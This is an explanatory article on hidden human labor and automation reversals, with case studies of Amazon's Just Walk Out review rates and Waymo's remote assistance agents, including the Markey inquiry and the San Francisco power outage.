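# Automation reversals and the hidden human labor behind autonomous systems

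## What hidden labor and automation reversals are, and how to measure them

Hidden labor is human work that a product needs to function but that its seller does not show to users or buyers. An automation reversal is when a firm gives work back to people after handing it to a machine. Both are relevant to judging how much of a job a machine does. Concealed staff make a system look more capable than it is, while a viral exposé or a story about rehiring can make it look less capable.

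Uber's identity check is a small case of hidden labor. In 2016 Uber began asking drivers for selfies, which its software compares with the photo on record. According to Gray and Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019), when a driver has shaved off his beard and the match fails, both photos go to a paid worker, perhaps in Hyderabad, who must decide before a timer runs out whether they show the same man. Neither the driver nor the passenger learns of it. Gray and Suri estimate that this happens in one of every 100 US pickups, about 13,000 times a day. Other cases have drawn far more attention, including the people who reviewed video for Just Walk Out, Amazon's system for cashierless stores. The best-known reversal is probably at Klarna, a Swedish payments company that went back to recruiting people for customer service after giving much of the work to an AI assistant.

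Labor can be hidden from some people and known to others. A company that orders labeled photographs knows that people label them, but someone who later uses its app may not. Hidden labor differs from AI washing, which means overstating the part AI plays in a product or in a business decision such as a layoff. A firm that blames AI for job cuts it would have made anyway is AI washing, even if it uses no hidden labor.

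### From the chess-playing Turk to Mechanical Turk

In 1770 the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen unveiled a carved wooden figure in robe and turban that sat at a cabinet and played chess. It toured Europe and America, and its opponents included Napoleon. Sadowski (2018) explains in *Potemkin AI* that before each exhibition Kempelen opened the cabinet to show a tangle of gears and levers, while a human chess master hid behind the fake machinery. Once the doors closed, the chess master moved the figure with magnets and levers, so spectators watched real chess and were mistaken only about who was playing it.

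Amazon borrowed the name for its Mechanical Turk, which started as an internal service for removing duplicates from the company's catalog, according to Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*. Jeff Bezos then decided to sell it to other businesses, as IEEE Spectrum recounts, and it opened in 2005 as a marketplace where people transcribed audio or captioned images for small sums. Its programming interface was new. Gray and Suri point out that it let a developer write code that hired a person, checked the answer and paid for it, much as ordinary code calls on a processor.

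Amazon was open about the human labor behind Mechanical Turk. Bezos called the service "artificial artificial intelligence", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Sadowski accepts that Amazon did not intend to deceive anyone about the workers, but argues that the interface still hid them because employers could command them as if operating a machine.

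Kauffman (2026), who relied on Amazon Mechanical Turk as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had once signed up for the platform. In 2018 Amazon tried to turn it into a tool for annotating AI training data, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. The company closed it for good on September 30, 2026. The closure also removed its workers from the human review workflows of two other Amazon services, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

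Mechanical Turk's closure doesn't show whether machines have taken over the small tasks, because the work could have moved to competitors that sell the same kind of labor. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) notes that Amazon gave no specific reason for the closure. Kauffman argues from long experience of the work that the workers' labor is still needed, but gives no count of tasks.

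### Four accounts of the people behind the machine

Ekbia and Nardi (2014) wrote the oldest of the main scholarly accounts, *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*. They argue that technology has shifted from automation, which aimed to keep people out of a system at nearly every point, to "heteromation", which pushes critical tasks onto end users. After automation drives people out of work, heteromation draws them back in for little or no pay. The examples in *Automation and Heteromation* (Nardi and Ekbia, 2017) include self-service checkouts, online reviews and Mechanical Turk.

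*On the Margins of the Machine* (Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović, 2015) also applies the idea to robots, including PARO, a furry robot seal for dementia patients. PARO's inventor describes it as acting autonomously, but observers in a US nursing home found that residents often ignored the seal until staff or relatives got them to interact with it.

Gray, an anthropologist, and Suri, a computer scientist, call this hidden labor "ghost work". Their central argument, the "paradox of automation's last mile", is that each attempt to eliminate human labor creates new tasks for humans in the last mile, the part of a job that people can do and software cannot. Once workers have trained the software to do one task, engineers move them to the next, and full automation gets further away as people think of new uses for AI.

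Taylor (2018) coined the term "fauxtomation" in *The Automation Charade*. A former McDonald's chief executive had praised the chain's touchscreen kiosks as machines that replace jobs. In the promotional video, Taylor saw customers entering their own orders for free while employees carried meals to tables. Taylor argues that automation is both real and an ideology that employers use to threaten workers, and that people who mistake fauxtomation for real automation come to believe that "machines are smarter than they really are".

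Sadowski's "Potemkin AI" is the narrowest of the four ideas and the closest to fraud. It covers services that supposedly run on sophisticated software but actually rely on humans acting like robots. Potemkin AI gives a false account of how a system works, as Kempelen did when he opened the cabinet, whereas a black box only hides the workings. Sadowski says the motives are profit and power. A company wants investors, and a police force gains power if people believe a tireless machine is watching them.

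Two of these ideas, heteromation and fauxtomation, cover much more than hidden labor. They also include work that nobody hides, such as a customer typing an order at a kiosk. Both are theories about who gets paid, so much of their material doesn't help a reader who wants to know what a machine can do.

A harder disagreement is over whether the human labor is temporary. Irina Raicu, an ethicist quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*, observes that some companies seem to treat human workers as an interim step while the technology improves. Tubaro and colleagues reject that view and call such work a structural part of AI production. Arets, introducing an interview with Casilli in *The myth of automation*, writes that AI "is and will remain dependent on human labour". Gray and Suri take a middle position, in which each task is temporary but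 new tasks keep appearing.

Decent evidence supports their version. Tubaro and colleagues report that by 2020 computers had become good at telling a dog from another animal, and labelers had moved on to separating street scenes and medical images pixel by pixel. But the last-mile argument predicts only that some human work will remain. It would hold whether a product needed an hour of human help per order or a second. Judging capability therefore requires knowing what kind of work the people do and how much.

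### Five roles

"There were people behind it" can refer to at least five jobs: labeling data to train a system, checking its output afterwards, advising it during operation, controlling it directly, and doing the whole task in its place. Tubaro and colleagues, who surveyed 908 workers on a French platform and interviewed dozens, distinguish preparation, verification and impersonation. Impersonation is too broad a category for machines that move, because answering a robot's query is very different from steering it.

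Labeling happens before the product does its job. One worker in the French study had to draw circles around tomatoes in pictures of salads and could not imagine why. Such work shows that the builders needed examples. However many people do it, it doesn't show whether people also do the finished product's job, or how well the system runs without them.

Checking is a form of human review, in which a person examines or corrects a system's output during or after the event. A transcriber in the same study listened to recordings from a virtual assistant, most of them 3 to 15 seconds long, and corrected the software's transcripts. The assistant was already operating without her. If the check comes after the customer has the result, the machine is completing the task alone, and the checkers' findings show its error rate.

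A system can be fairly capable and still depend completely on people if they check all its work before delivery. Julie Desk, a French email assistant that schedules meetings, got 80% of its work right, according to its maker, and people corrected the other 20%. But operators approved every reply before it went out. A headline could truthfully report either the 80% accuracy or the complete dependence on human approval.

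Remote assistance means that a person advises the machine during operation while the machine keeps control of its own movement. Ekbia and colleagues describe this design as "sliding autonomy", in which the robot does what it can and a person steps in to identify an image, make a choice or solve a difficult navigation problem. This implies that the machine can handle routine work but cannot make every judgment itself. It must also be able to wait safely for an answer.

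Teleoperation is direct control of a machine's movement by a person at a distance. What a machine does during teleoperation is evidence of good hardware and a good network connection, but it is little evidence of autonomy. Ekbia and colleagues note that steering every movement is tiring and inefficient, so a teleoperated robot may avoid obstacles by itself while the person sets its direction. Because the line between teleoperation and autonomy can blur in this way, an assessment should establish whether the person or the robot chooses the path.

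When a person does the whole task, the machine has shown no ability on that unit of work. A student told Tubaro and colleagues about an internship at a luxury travel start-up that advertised automated recommendations but sent all the work to people in Madagascar. Julie Desk's founders answered requests by hand for eight months before they had software to do it, partly to learn the patterns they would later code. Google Duplex, which phones restaurants to make reservations, used both software and people, who placed up to 25% of its calls as of May 2019.

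It is unclear how common outright substitution is. The investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed more than 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe in 2019 and found evidence of AI that matched their claims in about 60%. Newspapers reported that the other 40% used no AI, but MMC had only failed to find evidence that matched those companies' claims.

One person can fill several roles, since a correction may later become training data. A headcount that merges the roles therefore provides very little information.

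### Human time per unit

The quantity that allows comparison across products is human time per unit, where a unit may be a mile, a trip, an order or a transaction:

human time per unit = intervention rate × time per intervention

The intervention rate is how often a person steps in per unit. If two people attend to one problem, the time of both counts. To get from there to a payroll takes one more step:

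staff on duty = units per hour × human time per unit ÷ share of paid time spent working

The division matters because people wait between interventions. The saving is the difference between the result and the staff the old method needed. Firms often express it in full-time equivalents, each equal to the work of one full-time employee.

Two hypothetical businesses show how much the intervention rate can mislead. A chain of shops replaces its cashiers with cameras, and people review 70% of the transactions on video. A delivery company replaces its couriers with sidewalk robots, and 97% of the trips need no human help. On the other 3%, two technicians each spend 75 minutes driving out, freeing the robot and bringing it back.

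| | Shop checkout | Robot delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Human time per unit before | 180 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Intervention rate | 70% | 3% |
| Human time per intervention | 20 seconds | 150 minutes |
| Human time per unit after | 14 seconds | 4.5 minutes |
| Units per hour | 600 | 100 |
| Share of paid time spent working, before | 75% | 80% |
| Share of paid time spent working, after | 75% | 30% |
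| Staff on duty before | 40 | 25 |
| Staff on duty after | about 3 | 25 |

The shop has cut its checkout labor by 92%, even though its automation sounds like a sham. The reviewers would do more work than the cashiers did only if each review took more than four minutes. The robots have not reduced staffing, although they sound almost fully autonomous. Human working time per delivery fell by more than half, but breakdowns are unpredictable, so technicians spend most of their shift waiting for one. If technicians earn more than couriers, the company now pays more for staff than before.

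Published figures rarely include every term needed to calculate the labor. Gray and Suri give a rate for Uber's photo checks but no duration. If we guess that each check took 30 seconds, the 13,000 daily checks would take about 108 hours of work a day, or 0.3 seconds per ride across all US pickups. The rate can also be ambiguous. Julie Desk's was 20% counting corrections and 100% counting approvals. Only the 100% rate gives the labor when multiplied by the average time an operator spent on a reply.

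Piecework distorts the last term of the formula, the share of paid time spent working. Firms that pay by the task don't pay for waiting, so this share is close to 100% on their books, even though workers still spend unpaid time waiting. Gray and Suri met Joan, a Mechanical Turk worker in Houston who needed a ten-hour day to earn about $40, and Justin, who spent unpaid time looking up what a camelback couch was before he could label one. A company's bill for human help can therefore cover far fewer hours than people put in.

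## Amazon's cashierless stores

In stores with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, shoppers provide a payment method, take what they want and leave, and Amazon charges them afterwards. The first store opened to the public in Seattle in January 2018. Amazon built dozens of these convenience stores, called Amazon Go, and later installed the system in its larger Amazon Fresh supermarkets. In April 2024 a story spread that the automation was a front for more than 1,000 people in India who watched shoppers on camera. People in India did check a large number of purchases in 2022, but they worked from recordings rather than watching live, and Amazon has never said how long this took.

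### How the store works out who took what

In the standard version, the shopper taps a credit card or scans a palm at an entry gate. According to Amazon, the system links that payment method to a temporary numeric code that lasts until the shopper leaves. Several people can enter on one card. The cameras follow each person separately, and Amazon sends a single receipt. It once did this for a tour bus of 90 people.

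According to VentureBeat, which visited Amazon's test store in July 2024, installers make a 3D map of the shop and divide it into small areas that correspond to the products on sale. Ceiling cameras track each shopper's head and hands. When a hand enters a product area, the software estimates whether the shopper took something, and weight sensors in the shelves help with items that are hard for a camera to see, such as chewing gum. The software adds each item the shopper takes to a virtual cart and removes it if the shopper puts it back.

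Until 2024, separate models determined in sequence whether a shopper had touched a product area, which item it was, how many the shopper took, and whether the shopper put any back. Bad lighting or another shopper's arm could obscure a camera's view and make the results uncertain.

Amazon's software assigns a confidence level to each judgment. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech* (2024) that a person might verify a visit when confidence fell below a threshold. Staff also reviewed a small sample of videos, because the software can't check its own accuracy. Some of this checking happened before the customer got a receipt. Staff also labeled video to train the models.

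An anonymous Hacker News commenter, davidst, who claims to have worked on the first version of Amazon Go in 2015 and 2016, gives a similar account. Recordings of unclear events went into a queue, and the wait depended on the queue's length and how many people were working through it. When Amazon added something new to a store, such as a coffee machine, the system at first sent every interaction with it to people for labeling.

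The review queue helps explain a common complaint, that receipts came late. Day reported in *Amazon is removing its cashierless Just Walk Out system* (2024) that they arrived anywhere from a few minutes to hours after the visit. A reviewer could change the bill but had no part in letting anyone out of the store.

### How 700 reviews became a thousand people watching

The review figures come from a May 2023 report by the technology news site The Information on Amazon's struggle to control the system's costs and sell it to other big retailers. According to The Information's later summary, over 1,000 workers in India spent at least part of their time in mid-2022 labeling images and video for Amazon's software or checking some transactions. Just Walk Out required about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 20 to 50, according to a passage quoted in Retail Insight Network's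 *Just Walk Out is a dud, but Amazon is persevering* (2024). Amazon disputed the number of workers but acknowledged both the labeling and the checking.

The report attracted little attention. Its author, Theo Wayt, suspects that people were too impressed by AI at the time to be skeptical of it.

In early April 2024, The Information reported that Amazon was removing Just Walk Out from its US Fresh supermarkets. Gizmodo combined this news with the year-old figures. Pixel Envy's *Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Technology Is an Illusion* preserves a passage from the Gizmodo article: "The cashiers were simply moved off-site, and they watched you as you shopped." An extract from the article went viral.

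As the story spread, Gizmodo turned 700 reviews per 1,000 sales into 70% of sales, and readers mistook the checking of recordings for live surveillance. Pixel Envy, a technology blog, assumed that someone was watching "a live camera feed" and concluded that only 30% of transactions were automated. KUOW's *Is Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' technology powered by AI* repeated the claim that workers confirmed sales through a camera feed as customers walked out.

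Some commentators also drew conclusions about AI in general from the removal. Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024) concluded that AI wasn't ready to operate on its own in complex places full of people, such as grocery stores or roads. The textbook publisher McGraw Hill (2024) adapted the story for business classes, summarizing it as "Costly, error-prone tech scrapped".

### What Amazon denied and what it admitted

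Amazon published a rebuttal in mid-April. "Associates don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts," Amazon wrote, adding that computer vision did this automatically. It said employees labeled data to improve the models, as they do for most AI systems. Anyone who read only this post could reasonably have concluded that people played no part in producing individual receipts.

Jon Jenkins, Amazon's vice president in charge of Just Walk Out, said staff validated "a small portion of shopping visits" from recorded clips, according to Futurum Group's *Amazon Under Fire*. In Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024), Jenkins put the team at "way less than 1,000" people and said they helped make receipts accurate in a small percentage of cases. Amazon also said the share of sales needing review had fallen since 2022, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*.

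Kumar explained the 700 differently. When Amazon was setting up its first large stores, staff tagged a significant portion of the transactions there to train the software, which Kumar said was separate from producing receipts. Kumar told Del Rey that the reported figure "sounds high" and was probably a combination of training and checking. This is plausible, since Amazon was opening dozens of Fresh supermarkets between 2020 and 2022. But the internal target suggests that Amazon saw most of the reviews as a cost to eliminate. It would have had less reason to want so few if they had mainly been useful for training.

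Jenkins went further and told the research firm Forrester that claims of extensive human intervention had "no factual basis". According to Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out*, Jenkins said that small stores with near-identical layouts needed little or no human help, while a completely new format sometimes needed manual work at launch. These statements are hard to reconcile with the 2022 figures, unless Jenkins meant only the small stores or the system in 2024.

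When asked what percentage of receipts people reviewed, Kumar replied, "We don't share those numbers." Amazon also hasn't published how long each review took or how often reviewers changed the bill. The rate of changed bills would be the most useful figure for judging the software, because it would show how often its low-confidence results were wrong.

Some later coverage was too favorable to Amazon. In July 2024, GeekWire wrote that Amazon had "debunked" the reports and that the technology worked autonomously. The article mentioned people only as part of training, although Kumar had said three months earlier that people checked some receipts.

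### What the review rate can and can't show

At a rate of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, people reviewed at most 70% of sales, assuming each review concerned a single sale. The share could have been lower because one confusing visit could produce several reviews, and Wayt told KUOW that the count could include a shopper picking something up and putting it back. If the reviews had been spread randomly across sales, about half of all sales would have had none. But they probably clustered in big or complicated shopping trips, which would leave even more sales unreviewed.

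A review also doesn't necessarily mean the software made an error, since the reviewer may confirm its guess. And because Amazon chose the confidence threshold, it could have cut the number of reviews immediately by accepting more wrong bills. The rate therefore reflects Amazon's caution as well as the software's quality. Even so, 700 is a lot. Unless most of the reviews were for training, Amazon was unwilling in mid-2022 to let the software settle a large share of bills alone.

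Wooden, in *Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* (2024), wondered what the point is of an automated system that people have to look after. The answer depends on how much human time each sale takes. At 0.7 reviews per sale, reviewers would have worked as long as cashiers only if the average review took 1.4 times as long as the average checkout. That seems unlikely if a typical review meant watching a clip of someone reaching for a shelf, though a reviewer who had to reconstruct a whole visit from several cameras might have needed longer. Gizmodo's line about moving the cashiers off-site was therefore probably wrong about both the amount of checking and the live watching.

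The headcount suggests that the system may not have saved much labor. In 2023 Amazon counted more than 70 of its own stores with the system and more than 85 run by others. Spread across all of those stores, 1,000 people comes to about six per store, or about 14 if we count only Amazon's own. This comparison is rough because the staff figure is a year older than the store figures, and the six or 14 people would have to cover every shift. But a convenience store may not need many more cashiers than that. Amazon could still have saved money, because wages in India are lower.

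Much of the work was presumably labeling data to train the system, which can serve many stores, whereas checking grows with sales. The labor per store should therefore have fallen as Amazon added stores, at least if the new stores resembled the existing ones. davidst expected new products and fixtures to keep a well-staffed labeling team busy for a long time. For instance, an open bin of produce that shoppers rummage through would need many new examples and probably new algorithms.

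### Why Amazon took the system out of its supermarkets

Amazon removed Just Walk Out from 28 Fresh stores and two Whole Foods stores in the US. According to Modern Retail's *Amazon Briefing* (2024), Amazon said it made the change because shoppers liked skipping the line but also wanted to see their receipt as they shopped, find deals and know how much they were saving. Just Walk Out did not give them this information while they shopped. Its replacement, the Dash Cart, is a shopping cart with a scanner, a scale and a screen that shows a running total.

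Amazon reported that Dash Cart users spent 10% more than other Fresh shoppers. This is weak evidence that the carts were better, because people planning a big shop may be more likely to take one. But shoppers probably do want a running total, which matters more on a $200 grocery trip than when buying a sandwich. If human reviewers sometimes have to correct a bill after the shopper has left, any total shown during the visit is provisional.

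Hardware costs are the best-supported explanation. Kumar conceded to Del Rey that the carts would always be cheaper, because their cost grows with the number of shoppers while the cost of Just Walk Out grows with the floor area it covers. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* adds that the system needed high ceilings and sometimes extensive remodeling. According to Forrester, Amazon judged where the system would pay by how much a location earned per square foot. Supermarkets earn little by that measure, while stadiums and airports can charge far more for items such as bottled water.

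Supermarkets were difficult for the software too. Bryan Gildenberg, a retail consultant, told Modern Retail that their crowded displays kept cameras from seeing the shelves. Amazon was also redesigning its Fresh stores at the time, and a spokesman told Del Rey that Just Walk Out would have needed significant retraining for the new layouts and products.

Retail Insight Network instead claims that Amazon dropped the system because labeling had become too labor-intensive for the improvement it brought. Its evidence is the 2022 review rate, and nobody has published what the reviewers cost. The project's other large expenses included 2,000 technologists and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of cloud computing, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*.

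Amazon removed the system from its large stores but kept it in its small ones. Either floor area or the cost of human review could explain this, because large stores with changing layouts also produce more unclear events to review. Review costs probably contributed to the decision, but there is no good evidence that they were the main reason.

When Amazon replaced Just Walk Out with Dash Carts, it passed the scanning to customers, who do it for free, so the change wasn't an automation reversal in the usual sense. The carts also became less automated. Early versions used cameras to recognize what a shopper put in, but Day reports that newer ones have fewer cameras and a scanner that shoppers hold each item up to. Recognizing groceries automatically was apparently hard to do both well and cheaply, even inside a cart.

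### The system since 2024

In July 2024 Amazon announced a single model to replace the chain of models. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but it produces a receipt instead of text. It processes all the camera and sensor data together, so if a freezer door fogs up while two shoppers are reaching for yogurt, it can give more weight to the shelf sensors. Amazon said this would reduce receipt delays and the need for retraining when a store rearranged its shelves. Both had created work for people, but Amazon's announcement did not include an accuracy figure or a rate of human review.

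SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's Just Walk Out just walks out new use cases* (2025) reports that deployment costs had fallen by about 50% over a few years. Its author, the analyst Zeus Kerravala, met the Amazon managers responsible and is openly a fan of the product. The cameras can now work under ceilings as low as six or seven feet. Some stadiums use a single lane of cameras outside the concession area instead of covering all of it. Some airport shops have moved payment to the exit because tapping a card to enter put people off.

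In another version, each item carries an RFID tag, a small radio label that a gate reads as the shopper leaves, so the store doesn't need ceiling cameras or shelf sensors to recognize what they took. This suits clothing, which often has tags already. In an interview with SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon's Rajiv Chopra described an RFID "fast lane" as a focus of the business.

In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its Go and Fresh stores (15 and 57 respectively, according to Newser's *Amazon Gives Up on Its Go, Fresh Stores* (2026)). Most closed by February 1, but those in California stayed open longer to meet state requirements, according to VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon’s store closures may signal for unattended retail*. Amazon said that it had not found "the right economic model" for expanding the stores. The Fresh stores failed even after Amazon switched to carts, so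 checkout wasn't their only problem. The smaller Go stores also failed, so a small floor area wasn't enough to make a cashierless store profitable.

The technology did much better in other companies' buildings. The number of outside locations rose from more than 85 in 2023 to 170 in July 2024 and more than 360, in five countries, by January 2026. Over 40 of Amazon's North American warehouses also use it in their breakrooms. In September 2026, one of Amazon's certified partners, 365 Retail Markets (2026), announced a new store at Lake Washington Institute of Technology in Kirkland, Washington.

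This growth suggests that each sale needs less human attention than in 2022, but it doesn't prove that review has fallen to the old target. Stadiums and airports have high enough margins to pay for a fair amount of checking, and Amazon's total doesn't separate camera stores from RFID ones. Amazon has apparently published no review rate for the new model. The only public figure is from mid-2022, when Amazon was using software it has since replaced and the business included its own supermarkets.

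## Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, offers rides in driverless cars in 15 US cities. The cars can request advice from people in remote centers. In February 2026 Waymo disclosed that about 70 of these agents were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, a small fraction of the labor needed to drive them. But the cars sometimes wait for an answer. When many of them requested help at once during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, the agents fell behind. Stopped cars blocked traffic and delayed an ambulance.

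### How a request works

In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice that limits remote assistance to information and advice and leaves the automated driving system to decide how to act on them safely. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, led the work to distinguish remote assistance from remote control, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

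Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described how the company's remote assistance works in a letter to Senator Edward Markey on February 17, 2026. The driving software sends a request when it reaches an ambiguous scene where more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed alone. The system passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. Agents don't monitor particular cars beforehand. While the request is open, the software stays in control of the car and usually resolves the question before anyone answers. If it doesn't, the agent reviews the scene, sends advice and returns to a general pool. The exchange takes seconds on average.

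The car can reject the advice or delay following it. In a 2024 Waymo video, an agent suggests a path, but the car holds back because a cyclist is about to enter the path.

Some requests, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean, have little to do with driving. Others call for a path around an obstacle. A senior team in the United States handles collisions. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents. The senior team also has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used it outside training.

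A car waiting for an agent's answer may keep moving or stay stopped, depending on the question. McNamara stressed that the software keeps making decisions without an answer. But less than three weeks earlier, Waymo (2026) had told California regulators that a car requesting confirmation at a dark traffic light stays stopped until an agent responds.

### About 11 seconds of paid time per mile

Waymo had publicly explained its use of remote assistance agents in 2024, but their number and location were less well known. At a Senate hearing in early February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of them work in the Philippines, and McNamara's letter then gave the numbers.

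About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two Philippine cities. With about 70 on duty around the clock, they supported more than 400,000 paid trips and 4 million miles of driving a week. That allows a rough calculation of paid agent time:

70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 agent-hours a week

11,760 hours ÷ 400,000 trips = about 106 seconds per trip

11,760 hours ÷ 4,000,000 miles = about 10.6 seconds per mile

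A person driving at 15 to 20 mph, a plausible average for a city, spends 180 to 240 seconds on each mile. Waymo was therefore paying for about 4 to 6% as much agent time as human drivers would have spent driving the same miles. The gap would be wider if we counted the time taxi drivers spend parked between fares.

The figure of 10.6 seconds per mile overstates how long people spend helping, because agents wait between requests. If agents were busy half the time, they would spend 5.3 seconds per mile helping. Waymo hasn't published the share of time they are busy.

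However, the figure greatly understates the total labor behind the service. McNamara called the agents "a relatively small portion" of the staff who support the fleet. Mechanics repair the cars, depot workers prepare them for passengers, electricians maintain the chargers, and a separate support team talks to riders. Taxi drivers do some of this work themselves, such as cleaning and refueling, so a full comparison would require the hours worked on every job in both kinds of service.

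People outside Waymo also do some of the labor. When a car gets stuck, Waymo may send a crew to retrieve it, but sometimes a police officer or firefighter moves it first. Waymo and San Francisco officials agree that first responders move cars too often, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

The California Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) estimated that Waymo had one agent for roughly every 40 vehicles, including those parked or charging. If its cars drove 4 million miles a week at 15 to 20 mph, an average of 1,200 to 1,600 would be moving at any moment, or about 17 to 23 per agent.

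### What the companies refused to disclose

Markey had written to seven companies on February 3: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His letter asked how often their vehicles used remote assistance and how many of those sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). All seven refused to give an intervention rate, according to his office's report on the inquiry, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

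Waymo declined to tell Senator Markey how often its vehicles request remote help, saying competitors could use the rate to judge its engineering progress and growth plans. It also said the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well the system performs, because the software resolves most of them before an agent answers. May Mobility added that companies measure the rate differently, so a comparison could mislead.

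The objection to the raw number has some merit. A request to check for litter has nothing to do with driving, and a cautious system may send many unnecessary requests. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions that changed the driving plan, which would have excluded those cases. A company could publish that share with a definition. The commercial reason is more believable, since a rival would learn a good deal from the figures.

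The report also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas and the only one where a substantial share of agents had no US driver's license. Agents in the Philippines must hold a Philippine license, and Waymo trains them on the road rules in its service areas. Markey's office considers this unsafe because traffic laws differ between countries.

The report's concern about delay is weaker, because Waymo's agents take seconds to review a scene and reply. A signal takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and a US center, and 250 milliseconds between a car and a center abroad. Markey's office points to this gap and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Someone steering a car would notice the extra tenth of a second, but it adds little to the time an agent already takes. The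 scene can change while an agent reviews it, whether the agent is in the US or abroad.

California publishes a partial intervention rate. The state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) originally collected no detailed data on stopped cars. In 2024 it required companies to report "stoppage events", which it defined as stops of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 per 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate per mile as in the previous quarter.

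If the count of these stops uses the commission's definition, it excludes every request that an agent answered in under two minutes. It may include some stops where the car would have moved off by itself, because Waymo says it can't always tell whether the help was necessary.

Even if each stop took two minutes of an agent's time, the stops would account for only 0.6 seconds per mile, compared with the 10.6 seconds Waymo was paying for in February. Either the agents were idle for most of their shifts or they spent most of their working time on requests not included in the count. If they were never idle and took 20 seconds per request, they could have answered one every two miles. The public figures are therefore consistent with anything from one answered request per 200 miles to one every two miles. This range is rough because it combines national staffing in February with California stops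 from the summer, but a figure from Waymo could narrow it greatly.

### When advice amounts to driving

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that remote assistants can be drivers. He accepts that Waymo's agents don't steer, but says driving also involves working out what is on the road. An agent who tells a car the color of a traffic light has therefore done part of the driving, and Koopman cites a reported Waymo mishap that involved such an answer.

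Waymo told the Senate that an agent's guidance is "just one additional input". Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal has also been just one input to a car's computer for decades, and that supplying one input can be enough to make someone a driver. Koopman suggests treating the car as a driver-assistance system, which needs a human driver, for the tens of seconds that a request lasts.

The industry replies that the automated driving system checks every suggestion and won't follow an unsafe one. The system can also pull over if it loses contact with the agent. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's program and confirmed that it followed the 2023 best practice. But the auditors used the industry's own definition of remote assistance, so their finding doesn't address Koopman's objection to what that definition counts as assistance.

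Both sides agree that the software moves the car, so much of the dispute is over a word. In practice, it matters more whether the software can recognize bad advice. It probably can when the advice would send the car into a cyclist, because its sensors detect the cyclist. It has less information for judging a remote assistant's answer about what something means.

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children from the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped, as Texas law requires, and sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No," and the car then drove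 past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The software had correctly stopped the car on its own, and a person's mistake set the car moving again. Koopman's description fits this case better than the industry's, because the agent's answer apparently determined whether the car obeyed the law. Markey's office reasonably cites the incident as a reason to doubt that cars will ignore dangerous advice. The office also asks whether the agent had a US license or was working from delayed images. The agent was in Michigan, so a foreign license is an unlikely explanation.

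The human drivers on the road did no better. Six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and five of them had people at the wheel.

Remote advice may not explain Waymo's other school bus incidents. The Austin school district had reported several that school year, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Even after the recall, another Waymo car passed a stopped Austin school bus on March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

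### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

By Waymo's account, the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. Waymo began returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and agents took longer to answer. Some cars sat at intersections waiting for answers. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up parking or recalling the remaining cars.

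Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had declined to give the number of stoppages, but the company disclosed it three weeks later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's two-minute definition. The car eventually continued by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo pointed out that the total also includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic.

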